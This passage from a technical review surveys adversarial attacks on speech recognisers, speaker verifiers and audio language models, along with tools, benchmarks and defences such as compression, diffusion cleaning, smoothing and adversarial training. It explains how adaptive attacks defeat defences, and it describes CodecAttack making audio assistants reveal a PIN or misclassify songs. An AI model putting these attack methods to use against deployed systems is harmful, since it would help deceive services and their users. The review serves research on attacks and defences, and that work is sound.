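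| Compression | Word error rate, clean clips | Word error rate, attacked clips | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

The error rates compare each transcript with what the speaker said. A phrase that shares no words with the original gives an error rate of 100%, or more if it is longer than the original. For example, replacing four words with seven different ones gives 7/4 = 175%. These longer phrases raise the average to 128.7%.

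No compressed clip produced the attacker's exact phrase, but the attack still made the transcripts less accurate. With MP3, the error rate was 78.0% on attacked clips and 40.0% on clean ones, a difference of 38 percentage points. With AMR, the difference was about 18 points. Some of the attacker's words may also have survived compression, because the success rate counts only perfect matches and the paper doesn't compare the compressed clips' transcripts with the target phrases.

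AMR removed more of the damage than MP3 but raised the error rate on clean speech by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for MP3. Based on the figures in the table, AMR gives fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 44% of the clips, so a service that rarely faces attacks would get better transcripts with MP3.

The success rate of 92.45% can't come from exactly 500 clips, since 462 successes would be 92.4% and 463 would be 92.6%. Das and colleagues may have left some clips out. They don't explain why their rate is lower than the 100% that Carlini and Wagner reported for the same recordings. The rates may differ because Carlini and Wagner chose only phrases short enough to fit each clip.

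The biggest limitation is that the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they computed every perturbation for uncompressed audio, and say that an attack designed for compressed audio was "prohibitively slow and often does not converge". That finding applies only to the attack they had in 2018, and a better one could still succeed. The abstract's claim that compression "effectively eliminate[s] targeted attacks" is therefore too broad.

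### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

ADAGIO offers one speech recogniser, one attack and two defences. To test other models, researchers use software libraries, which require some programming. The best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. It works with images, tables, video and audio, and also includes attacks that poison training data or steal a model.

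For speech, the Toolbox includes Carlini and Wagner's attack and Qin and colleagues' masked attack. Its speech recognition documentation describes the recognisers DeepSpeech (versions 2 and 3), Espresso and Lingvo, the model that Qin and colleagues attacked. All three take lists of audio samples, so the attacks change the waveform. Users can attach a defence, such as MP3 compression or resampling, to a recogniser as a setting. NewReleases' *ART 1.4.2* records an update that made the MP3 defence work with DeepSpeech. Users can therefore repeat much of ADAGIO's experiment in code.

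The Toolbox also has dozens of general attacks on classifiers, including all seven that Facchinetti and colleagues used on emotion recognition. These attacks change the classifier's input, so if the input is a spectrogram, the user has to check that the attack still works after the spectrogram is converted to audio.

Support for audio is limited in other ways. The Toolbox can average an attack over random transformations, but the documented ones are for images (rotation, cropping, brightening, noise and blur). None simulates a room, so anyone who wants to test playback through a loudspeaker has to add that simulation.

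In *Attacks on the neural network and defense methods*, Korenev, Belokrylov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise spoken digits from mel spectrograms with 99% accuracy, which projected gradient descent reduced to zero. The Toolbox defences they tried, which they don't name, either caused errors or didn't bring the accuracy close to its original level. Korenev and colleagues blame the library for being designed around TensorFlow and Keras, when their model used PyTorch. However, the Toolbox also supports PyTorch, so the cause may have been their configuration.

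The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is still in use in 2026, but its maintenance has slowed. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes it as "under continuous development". According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the latest version dates from July 2025, and the library as a whole had about 27,700 downloads in 30 days. In June 2026, OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, dated the last change to 12 December 2025.

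Recent work has also done little to improve audio support. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for more image models and the removal of all code that works only with TensorFlow 1. The removed code probably includes the Lingvo recogniser, although the documentation still describes it.

Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in all versions up to 1.20.1, in a component that loads models for robustness tests. An attacker who can supply the model file can run any code on the tester's system.

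### robust_speech

Most attack libraries are designed for image classifiers. Olivier explains in *robust_speech* that they are hard to use with speech because recognisers take inputs of different lengths, use complicated losses and often contain recurrent networks. The robust_speech library is therefore built on SpeechBrain, a toolkit that already handles these things for ordinary speech research.

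The library supports encoder-decoders with recurrent networks or transformers, a CTC model like DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, and transducers, which are common in live transcription. Its attacks work on waveforms and include projected gradient descent, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the masked attack, and two that need no gradients (the genetic algorithm and Kenansville, which deletes weak frequencies). Users can also compute a perturbation on one model and test it on another. The library is weaker on defences, and adversarial training is listed as still in development.

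Olivier and Raj set the loudness of some attacks by choosing a signal-to-noise ratio, which the program converts into a limit for each recording:

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x‖ / 10^(SNR/20)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared samples. At 20 dB, the perturbation can have a tenth of the recording's strength, and at 30 dB about 3%. A quiet recording gets a quieter perturbation, so the results are easier to compare across clips.

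Olivier and Raj ran the attacks on several models and found that some work less well than earlier studies suggested. The genetic algorithm had succeeded in 87% of attempts to change single words. When they gave it the easier task of causing any error in whole sentences, at 20 dB, the word error rates of seven recognisers rose from 3–6% to only 11–25%.

Kenansville had little effect unless the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 dB, at which point people could easily hear the change. Olivier and Raj suggest that it may work best on recordings that are already hard to recognise. Similarly, in Armory's tests on DeepSpeech 2, Kenansville raised the word error rate from 10% to 27% at 20 dB, but only to 11% at 30 dB. The defence Armory tested raised the error rate at 20 dB further, to 36%.

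Olivier estimates that the first example script takes about 30 hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, and recommends using 100 clips for all but the final round of experiments. At that sample size, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell similar models apart.

The library's instructions specify PyTorch 1.8 to 1.10.1, versions from 2021. Nobody appears to have updated the library for current software, so using it in 2026 means setting up an old environment. Olivier and colleagues have put the adversarial examples from their transfer study on Hugging Face, so people who only want to test a recogniser don't need to generate their own.

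### SpeakerGuard

*SpeakerGuard*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a PyTorch library for speaker recognition. The library includes two neural networks (an x-vector system and AudioNet) and i-vector, an older statistical model. Users can test verification, closed-set identification and open-set identification on data that the library downloads automatically.

The library has six attacks. Four are white-box: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and two versions of Carlini and Wagner's image attack. The other two, FakeBob and SirenAttack, are black-box. Chen and colleagues added FakeBob in November 2022, partly so that users could run it without Kaldi. Their original code needed that software, which they call "messy".

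SpeakerGuard has far more defences designed for speech than the other libraries. It includes two forms of adversarial training and 22 input transformations, some of which change the waveform while others change the acoustic features computed from it. Users can combine several defences in sequence or by averaging.

Its most useful feature is probably support for adaptive attacks, which ADAGIO lacks. The instructions describe two tests. In one, the attacker computes the perturbation on an undefended model and then tries it on a defended one. In the other, the attacker computes it with the defence in place. Because the defence is randomised, the program averages the gradient over several runs at each step, much as other attacks average over simulated rooms.

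The instructions warn that the example's adaptive attack may be too weak, and suggest using more steps or more averaging. This matters for any library, because a defence can look strong only because the user stopped the attack too early.

SpeakerGuard requires PyTorch 1.6.0, from 2020, and shows no clear sign of maintenance in 2026. It is still fairly easy to extend, because a programmer can add a speaker model by writing three functions: one to run the model, one to return scores and one to make the decision.

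### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests about 20 speech recognisers under 114 conditions. Most are conditions that might occur in ordinary use, such as accents, background noise, echoes and sound effects. The benchmark includes no defences because its purpose is to compare models.

It includes two untargeted white-box attacks on the waveform, with signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB. One uses projected gradient descent to compute a perturbation for each recording. The other computes a universal perturbation from a separate set of clips.

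Shah and colleagues subtract the word error rate on clean speech from the rate under attack. The table shows this increase for some of the English models. Scores for ordinary disturbances use a different scale that also accounts for how much each disturbance lowers the sound quality, so they can only be compared with one another. Lower numbers are better on both scales.

| Model | Ordinary disturbances | Attack on each recording | Universal attack |
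|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |

A speech model that handles ordinary noise well can still be vulnerable to attack. Whisper large was the most robust to ordinary disturbances, but attacks on individual recordings raised its error rate by 54 percentage points.

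Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to adversarial attacks. That fits the results for attacks on individual recordings, but wav2vec 2.0 large did worst of these six models against the universal attack. Whisper base had the opposite pattern. The paper also averages the two attacks, which hides this difference because the increases from the attack on individual recordings are much larger.

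The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark contains, and a model that resists its two attacks may still fail against a stronger one. The universal perturbation raised the error rates of these Whisper models by only 3 to 6 percentage points, but Raina and colleagues' short sound made Whisper return an empty transcript for almost every clip. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every clip when Olivier and Raj ran it on wav2vec 2.0.

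Shah and colleagues released the code for their benchmark and most of its altered recordings. They left out the adversarial recordings because users have to compute new attacks for each model. The benchmark is newer than robust_speech and SpeakerGuard, but there is no clear evidence of work on it in 2026.

| Tool | Speech models | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Three recognisers, plus classifiers the user supplies | Two for speech, dozens of general ones | MP3 and resampling for audio, many general ones |
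| robust_speech | Encoder-decoder, CTC, transducer, wav2vec 2.0 | Gradient, genetic, masked, transfer and others | Adversarial training (in development) |
| SpeakerGuard | i-vector, x-vector, AudioNet | Four white-box, two black-box | 22 input transformations, two kinds of adversarial training |
| Speech Robust Bench | About 20 recognisers | Two white-box, untargeted | None |

### Demonstrations since ADAGIO

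Most later demonstrations let people listen to attacks but not run them. SpeakerGuard's project page has downloadable recordings sorted by attack, strength and defence, so listeners can compare the same attack at different strengths. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* has a page of attacked speech samples for recognisers trained in different ways.

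The Toolbox's DeepSpeech notebook, a document that mixes text with code the reader can run, is closer to ADAGIO. It turns "the university" into "the universal" and "again again" into "gain gain", then plots and plays the altered clips. The reader can change the target text or settings, but has to install the software first.

The notebook also prints the loss every five steps, so readers can see setbacks in the search that a table of final success rates doesn't show. In the first stage, the loss falls from 70 to 26 by step 40, then jumps to 44, probably because the program found a working perturbation and lowered the cap on its size.

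There appears to be no tool like ADAGIO for emotion, health or other paralinguistic classifiers. One would be useful because users could listen to the original and adversarial audio and judge whether the emotion itself had changed.

### What people learn by listening

In ADAGIO, a user can click on a pause in the waveform to hear the perturbation with no speech masking it. Listening is useful because a figure such as −31 dB doesn't show whether a perturbation sounds like hiss, an echo or a bad microphone, or where it is easiest to hear.

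Reading the transcript also shows whether DeepSpeech misspelled a few harmless words or missed the only important one, since a word error rate of 78% could mean either.

The waveform display is less helpful. When the recording fills a plot 100 pixels high, a perturbation at −31 dB is only about three pixels high, so a user who looked without listening would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

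Trying only a few clips can also make a defence seem much more effective than it is. In Jane's session, MP3 compression restored the correct transcript, but across the whole experiment the error rate after compression was 78%.

Users are also poor judges of how noticeable an attack is, because they know what they have changed. Carlini and colleagues had this problem with their disguised "call 911" command in 2016. ADAGIO labels the original recording, so the user always knows which version is playing. A tool could avoid this by hiding the labels and asking the user to pick out the altered clip, as Cisse and colleagues did in their listening test. Collecting the answers would also provide the larger listening tests that many of these studies lack.

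Das and colleagues report no user study. Nobody appears to have measured whether using such a tool helps people understand attacks or build defences better than only reading the results does.

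## Cleaning the audio before recognition

The MP3 compression tested in ADAGIO is an *input transformation*, a step g that changes the audio before the recogniser f receives it. The system outputs f(g(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ), and a service can add such a step without retraining its model.

Cleaning the audio can stop an attack because a perturbation is usually more fragile than speech. Recognisers learn from many voices and microphones, so small changes to normal speech rarely matter. An attacker's search often stops at a δ that barely works, and only for one exact list of samples. Lossy compression discards faint sounds, which may include the perturbation. Resampling to a lower rate removes high frequencies, and filters weaken chosen bands. Rounding 16-bit samples to 6 bits leaves 64 levels that are 1,024 apart, so a change of 100 leaves the rounded value the same about 90% of the time.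 All these steps also remove some of the speech, so stronger cleaning causes more errors on recordings that haven't been attacked.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In an *adaptive attack*, which SpeakerGuard can run, the attacker includes the defence in the optimisation:

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

If g is a filter, attackers can compute the gradient through it directly. MP3 compression is harder to differentiate because it rounds numbers, so its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore use the *straight-through estimator*. They run the real compression to compute the loss, but compute the gradient as if g had returned its input unchanged.

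Carlini and Wagner used this estimator in 2018 to make adversarial examples that survived MP3 compression. Individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over the search. The perturbations were easier to hear, at about 15 dB louder (5.6 times the amplitude) than those not made to survive compression. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, a perturbation at their original average of −31 dB would peak at about 282, and one 15 dB louder would peak at about 1,585.

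### Comparing two transcripts

A service can also use a transformation to detect attacks. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording before and after a transformation and raise an alarm if the two transcripts differ by more than a set share of their characters. They tested filtering, rounding, resampling and two methods that rebuild the speech from a compact description:

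- **Mel inversion** computes a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, discards the phase, and estimates a new waveform from what is left.
- **Linear predictive coding** (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

To fool the detector, an adaptive attacker must make the transcripts of x + δ and g(x + δ) both match the target, so the loss has a term for each. The table shows results for DeepSpeech on equal numbers of clean and attacked clips, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Without a defence, the perturbations peaked at an average of 81 on the 16-bit scale.

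| Transformation | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack capped at 500 | Average peak that reduced the detector to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 92 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | 215 |
| Resampling to 6,000 Hz | 100% | 50% | 342 |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | 2,167 |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |

Filtering worked almost perfectly against the ordinary attack, but an adaptive attacker could defeat it with a perturbation only 1 dB louder. Mel inversion and LPC forced the attacker to raise the perturbation to about 30 times its original amplitude, which anyone would hear.

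The detector doesn't change the transcript, so it adds no word errors. However, it has to run the recogniser twice, any false alarm blocks a legitimate command, and it can't reliably recover what the speaker said. Even without an adaptive attacker, universal perturbations were harder to detect (83% to 92% detection accuracy) because they garble the transcript instead of replacing it with a very different phrase.

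### Removing noise with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure, the method that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) present in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, first adds noise z to the recording:

xₙ = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

where a is slightly below 1 and shrinks as the number of steps n grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in n steps. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the model fills in what speech normally sounds like. Too much noise drowns out the words as well. Under a ten-step attack, accuracy was 89% with three diffusion steps and 67% with ten.

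Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on a classifier of spoken digits. The attacker knew the defence, computed gradients through the whole diffusion process, and could change each sample by at most 0.002 of full scale (66 on the 16-bit scale). After 100 attack steps, the undefended classifier was right 1% of the time, and so were classifiers protected by five kinds of filtering, smoothing and resampling. With AudioPure, the classifier was right 84% of the time. On clean digits, AudioPure lowered accuracy from 100% to 97%. It also raised processing time for a one-second clip from 0.1 to 1 second on a gaming graphics card.

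The 84% is best read as an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. Fan and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers have succeeded with adaptive attacks against diffusion cleaning.

Digits are also an easy case. On a set of four spoken keywords, AudioPure's accuracy was 91% on clean clips and 61% under a ten-step attack. For whole sentences in Portuguese, Nafez and colleagues combined diffusion cleaning with a fine-tuned Whisper model. The word error rate was 29.4% on clean speech and 54.4% under a transferred attack that did not account for the cleaning. A model they trained to resist attacks had error rates of 15.1% and 21.7%. Cleaning can be counterproductive for fake-speech detectors. Kayhan and Yan explain that these detectors depend on subtle traces of synthesis, which the diffusion model may remove.

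### Rebuilding speech with a vocoder

A vocoder can do the same job as mel inversion but produces more natural speech. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, reduced each recording to a mel spectrogram and used a neural vocoder to turn it back into sound. They ran Qin and colleagues' masked attack on two recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 and a transformer from the Espresso toolkit, with 100 audiobook clips. All figures are word error rates:

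| System | Clean speech | Attacked, against the speaker's words | Attacked, against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2 with vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Transformer with vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Transformer trained on noisy speech, with vocoder | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The vocoder removed the attacker's phrase completely and recovered many of the speaker's words, but the attacker in these tests did not know the vocoder was there. When Żelasko and colleagues attacked the vocoder and a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 together, the error rate against the speaker's words was 97.6%, up from 37.2% with the unaware attacker. The error rate against the attacker's target phrase was 93.0%, so the attacker could corrupt the transcript but could not make it match the target.

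That last result may be partly due to the short search, which ran for at most 125 steps. Hussain and colleagues used 5,000 steps against mel inversion and eventually forced transcripts close to the target.

### Adding noise and voting

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the model on each, and takes a vote. For a classifier, this comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies. Then no perturbation with ‖δ‖ < R can change the winning label, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared samples and

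R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so for p = 0.9 it is 1.28. The guarantee holds however the attacker computes δ, because a small shift hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies. It covers only perturbations smaller than R, and it guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

A large R requires heavy noise, which lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues used AudioPure to clean the noisy copies, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies per clip. They guaranteed a correct label for only 40% of the digits at R = 0.25, which corresponds to moving every sample of a one-second clip by about 0.002. In their ordinary tests, which used far less noise, 84% of the digits were still labeled correctly under actual attacks of almost exactly that size.

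Voting on transcripts is harder because so many sentences are possible. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, which leaves no majority. They therefore used ROVER, a program that lines up the transcripts and votes on each word. Suppose three copies give "turn in the light", "learn on the light" and "turn on the right". None is correct, but the word-by-word vote gives "turn on the light".

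Adding noise with σ = 0.01 raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate on clean speech from 9.7% to 27%. Voting on whole sentences left it at 27%, while ROVER with 16 copies lowered it to 20%. Combining ROVER with training on noisy speech lowered it to 9%.

Olivier and Raj then ran an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 clips, averaging gradients over 16 noisy copies. The attack always came close to its target, with a word error rate of at most 8%, so the useful measure is how loud it had to be:

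| Defence | Clean word error rate | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, trained on noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, no retraining | 17% | 10 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, trained on noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, no retraining | 31% | 5 dB |

MP3 compression does surprisingly well here. It lowered accuracy by one percentage point and forced the attacker to use 3.5 times the amplitude, while the mildest smoothing lowered accuracy by three points and forced the attacker only another 2 dB higher. Smoothing had a clearer advantage against untargeted attacks, which ruined every transcript at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB with MP3 compression but needed louder perturbations, at 10 to 15 dB, against smoothing.

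Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. If a noisy copy's transcript stays within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability p, it will still do so more than half the time after any perturbation smaller than R. The guarantee has little practical value at these noise levels. For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, R is 0.0128, which allows a change of about 1.5 per sample on the 16-bit scale in a five-second clip. Checking the guarantee for one recording would also take thousands of recogniser runs.

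### Neural codecs as a defence

A *neural audio codec* compresses sound with a trained encoder and rebuilds it with a trained decoder. Between them, a codebook approximates the encoder's output, as in discrete-token language models. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, and so on. A few codebooks keep only the rough shape of the sound, while many preserve fine detail, including an adversarial perturbation.

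*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, March 2026) tested three such codecs against untargeted attacks. The table gives word error rates for the base version of Whisper, which scored 5.3% on clean speech with no codec. The first attack ignored the codec and could change each sample by up to 0.001 of the recording's peak. The second used the straight-through estimator and could change each sample by up to 0.005 of the peak.

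| Codec and bitrate | Unaware attack, 0.001 | Straight-through attack, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% (ordinary attack) |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbps | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 4.5 kbps | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbps | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The neural codecs do better partly because the bitrates are very low, and MP3 and Opus damage speech badly at those bitrates. On wav2vec 2.0, the unaware attack caused a word error rate of 10.1% with no codec and 17.5% with MP3, so MP3 compression did more harm than the attack. The neural codecs lowered the rate to between 5.2% and 6.3%. They probably add no more than about two percentage points to the word error rate on clean speech, because even under attack their error rates were within about two points of the clean baseline.

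The low error rates in the last column are suspicious. An attacker who knows about the codec and may use five times the amplitude should do more damage than an unaware one, yet the error rates for the neural codecs fell. The attack probably failed to find good perturbations. The straight-through estimator ignores the codebooks, and Prescott and colleagues found that the attack's loss barely changed during the search.

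They therefore replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average when computing gradients:

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ² / τ)

where dⱼ is the distance from the feature to entry j. Take a feature of 0.40 and entries at 0.3 and 0.6. With τ = 0.1 the average is about 0.43, and with τ = 0.01 it is 0.31, close to the codec's real choice of 0.3. The average changes smoothly with the feature, so it has a useful gradient. The attack lowers τ during the search, and the final test uses the real codec.

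This attack generally caused much higher error rates than the other two. It also largely removed the advantage of using a medium number of codebooks, which had seemed best against the unaware attack. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ, so a better-tuned attack might raise error rates further. They did not test targeted attacks.

### Attacks that survive compression

The neural codec that stopped Sadasivan and colleagues' attack on an audio language model was EnCodec, but their attack did not take it into account. In May 2026, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, presented CodecAttack, which uses a codec to build the perturbation:

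minimise ℓ(C_b(D(E(x) + δ)), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E and D are EnCodec's encoder and decoder, and δ changes the encoder's output before the codebooks quantize it. C_b is Opus compression at bitrate b, which the program picks at random between 16 and 128 kbps for most of the search. The attack requires access to the target model's parameters.

In one scenario, the attacker makes a banking assistant reveal a PIN or confirm a transfer. An attempt counts as successful if the exact target text appears in the answer. The table compares CodecAttack with an attack on the samples that had the same training and loudness, using 50 recordings:

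| Compression | CodecAttack, Qwen2-Audio | Attack on samples, Qwen2-Audio | CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 62% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 76% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 82% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% | 80% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% | 66% |

The search did not use MP3 or AAC. In tests with music instead of speech, Qwen2.5-Omni classified a song as free of copyright matches in 100% of attempts after Opus or MP3 compression at 128 kbps, and in 84% after AAC compression.

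Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. EnCodec's decoder produces changes mostly below 4,000 hertz, where other codecs also keep the most detail. CodecAttack put 88% of its energy in that range, compared with 70% for the attack on samples. Without practice on compressed audio, CodecAttack's success on one music task fell to zero at 32 kbps and below.

The attack on samples succeeded only 26% of the time even at 192 kbps, where Opus changes speech very little. It may have been a weak attack, so the comparison doesn't prove that perturbing samples is hopeless. Roh and colleagues also say that no earlier attack had survived a codec, but Carlini and Wagner had already reported one that survived MP3 compression.

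CodecAttack's perturbation is loud. In the banking test the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had about half the amplitude of the speech. The attack did not transfer between the three models tested. AAC stopped it almost completely on speech for two of the models, but an attacker could add AAC to the search. Roh and colleagues tested delivery through Opus, MP3 and AAC, but not through the neural codecs that Sadasivan and colleagues recommend.

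Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, perturb the features of another codec, DAC, mainly for speed. Their trained network produced a targeted attack on a speaker verifier in 0.0035 seconds, and its attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time. They leave defences to future work.

### Which defences withstood an adaptive attack

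| Defence | Cost on clean audio | What remained under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by filtering, rounding or resampling | Second transcription, false alarms | Nothing, against fairly quiet perturbations |
| Detection by mel inversion or LPC | Second transcription, false alarms | 86–95.5% accuracy up to a peak of 500, none above about 2,500 |
| MP3 | 1 point of word error rate | Attack succeeds, but 11 to 15 dB louder |
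| AudioPure, spoken digits | 3 points of accuracy | 84% accuracy at 0.002 of full scale |
| Vocoder, DeepSpeech 2 trained on noise | About 7 points of word error rate | Target phrase blocked, speaker's words lost |
| Smoothing, trained on noise | 3 to 6 points of word error rate | Attack succeeds, but 13 to 19 dB louder |
| Neural codecs | Probably 2 points or less | Much less than weaker attacks suggested |

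For whole sentences, cleaning most dependably helps by forcing a targeted attack to be louder. This is useful when someone is listening, but not when a program processes an uploaded file that nobody plays. MP3 compression is a sensible first step because it takes little computation, and mel inversion is the best-supported detector. The evidence for diffusion cleaning and neural codecs is less certain because their results depend on how well the attacker can approximate a gradient.

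## Training models to resist attacks

In *adversarial training*, a developer attacks the model while it is learning, so that it also learns the right answers for altered recordings. Cleaning a recording, by contrast, leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before.

### A minimisation over a maximisation

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss. Working with images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

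minimise over θ: 𝔼[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Each training step runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current model to find a perturbation δ that raises the loss on each example, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on x + δ. This makes those perturbations less effective, so the next step has to compute new ones.

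If the worst loss for an example were low, no perturbation within the limit could fool the model on it. But projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a high loss that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and reached similar losses almost every time, which suggests that other gradient attacks would do little better. Under the strongest attack tested, their networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

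The protection also covers only the kind of perturbation used in training. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rebuilds the entire recording from altered features, so training on perturbations that limit the change to each sample doesn't cover it.

Latif and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on attacked clips in 2018. For speech recognition, *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that adversarial training lowered the word error rate under attack from as much as 90% to 55%. It also lowered the error rate on normal speech from 18.3% to 16.5%, whereas later studies usually found a small loss of accuracy on normal speech.

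### Why speech makes it expensive

Each PGD step in adversarial training requires another forward and backward pass through the network. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 30 hours of Polish speech, an epoch took 0.42 hours with ordinary training and 2.91 hours with ten-step PGD adversarial training, about seven times as long.

Using fewer steps shortens training but may not help. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) gives estimates for a fake-speech detector built on a small Whisper encoder. One step added about 25% to the training time and raised the equal error rate from 0.95% to 1.02%. Five steps added 115% and lowered the error rate to 0.87%, while ten added 220% with almost no further improvement.

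Recognisers are also harder to protect than classifiers because they make many decisions per recording. At each position, Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 tokens, and a wrong choice affects the ones after it. In an example from Nafez and colleagues, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late. Under attack, Whisper outputs a subtitle credit and a message thanking the viewer for watching. The text is fluent, so a reader has no sign that anything went wrong.

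A third drawback is that full adversarial training makes speech foundation models harder to reuse. Developers often leave a model's parameters fixed and train only a small classifier for each new task. Full adversarial training changes the whole model, so they would have to repeat it for every task.

### Movement and margin

In October 2026, Mousavi and colleagues described a way to make a foundation model more robust before anyone has chosen the tasks it will be used for. They tested the method on the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

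In their set-up, the program averages each layer's output over time and rescales it, giving one list of numbers q per layer. Each task then learns its own mixture of the L layers:

z(x) = α₁q₁(x) + … + α_L q_L(x)

where the weights α are never negative and add up to 1. A linear classifier computes a score for each label from z. The boundary between two labels is the set of points where their scores are equal.

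A perturbation moves the representation from z(x) to z(x + δ). If m(x) is the distance from z(x) to the nearest boundary, the label can't change as long as:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < m(x)

Suppose z has just two numbers and the classifier chooses between "angry" and "sad". The angry score minus the sad score is:

f(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 2

A clip at z = (0.6, 0.3) has f = 1.8 + 1.2 − 2 = 1, so the label is "angry". The distance to the boundary is f divided by the length of the weight list (3, 4), which is 5, so the margin is 1 / 5 = 0.2. Three perturbations show how the condition works:

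| Movement of z | Length | New f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.09, −0.12) | 0.15 | 0.25 | angry |
| (−0.15, −0.20) | 0.25 | −0.25 | sad |
| (0.20, −0.15) | 0.25 | 1 | angry |

The last movement is longer than the margin but runs parallel to the boundary, so the label stays the same. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

A defender can make the representation move less or move the boundary further away. Raising the score difference isn't enough to widen the margin. Doubling all the numbers in f doubles the difference to 2, but it also doubles the length of the weight vector to 10, so the margin is still 0.2. Ordinary classifier training can lower its loss this way without making the label harder to change.

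### Stabilising every layer

The first stage of the method limits the movement of every layer. It can't focus on the layers that matter most, because each future task will use its own weighted average of the layers. A weighted average can't move further than the layer that moves furthest, so limiting every layer's movement limits the movement of any average a task might use.

Let d_ℓ be the squared movement of layer ℓ, scaled so that layers are comparable. The attacker's side of the training maximises a smooth version of the largest d_ℓ:

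D = (1/β) · log[(1/L) · Σ exp(β · d_ℓ)]

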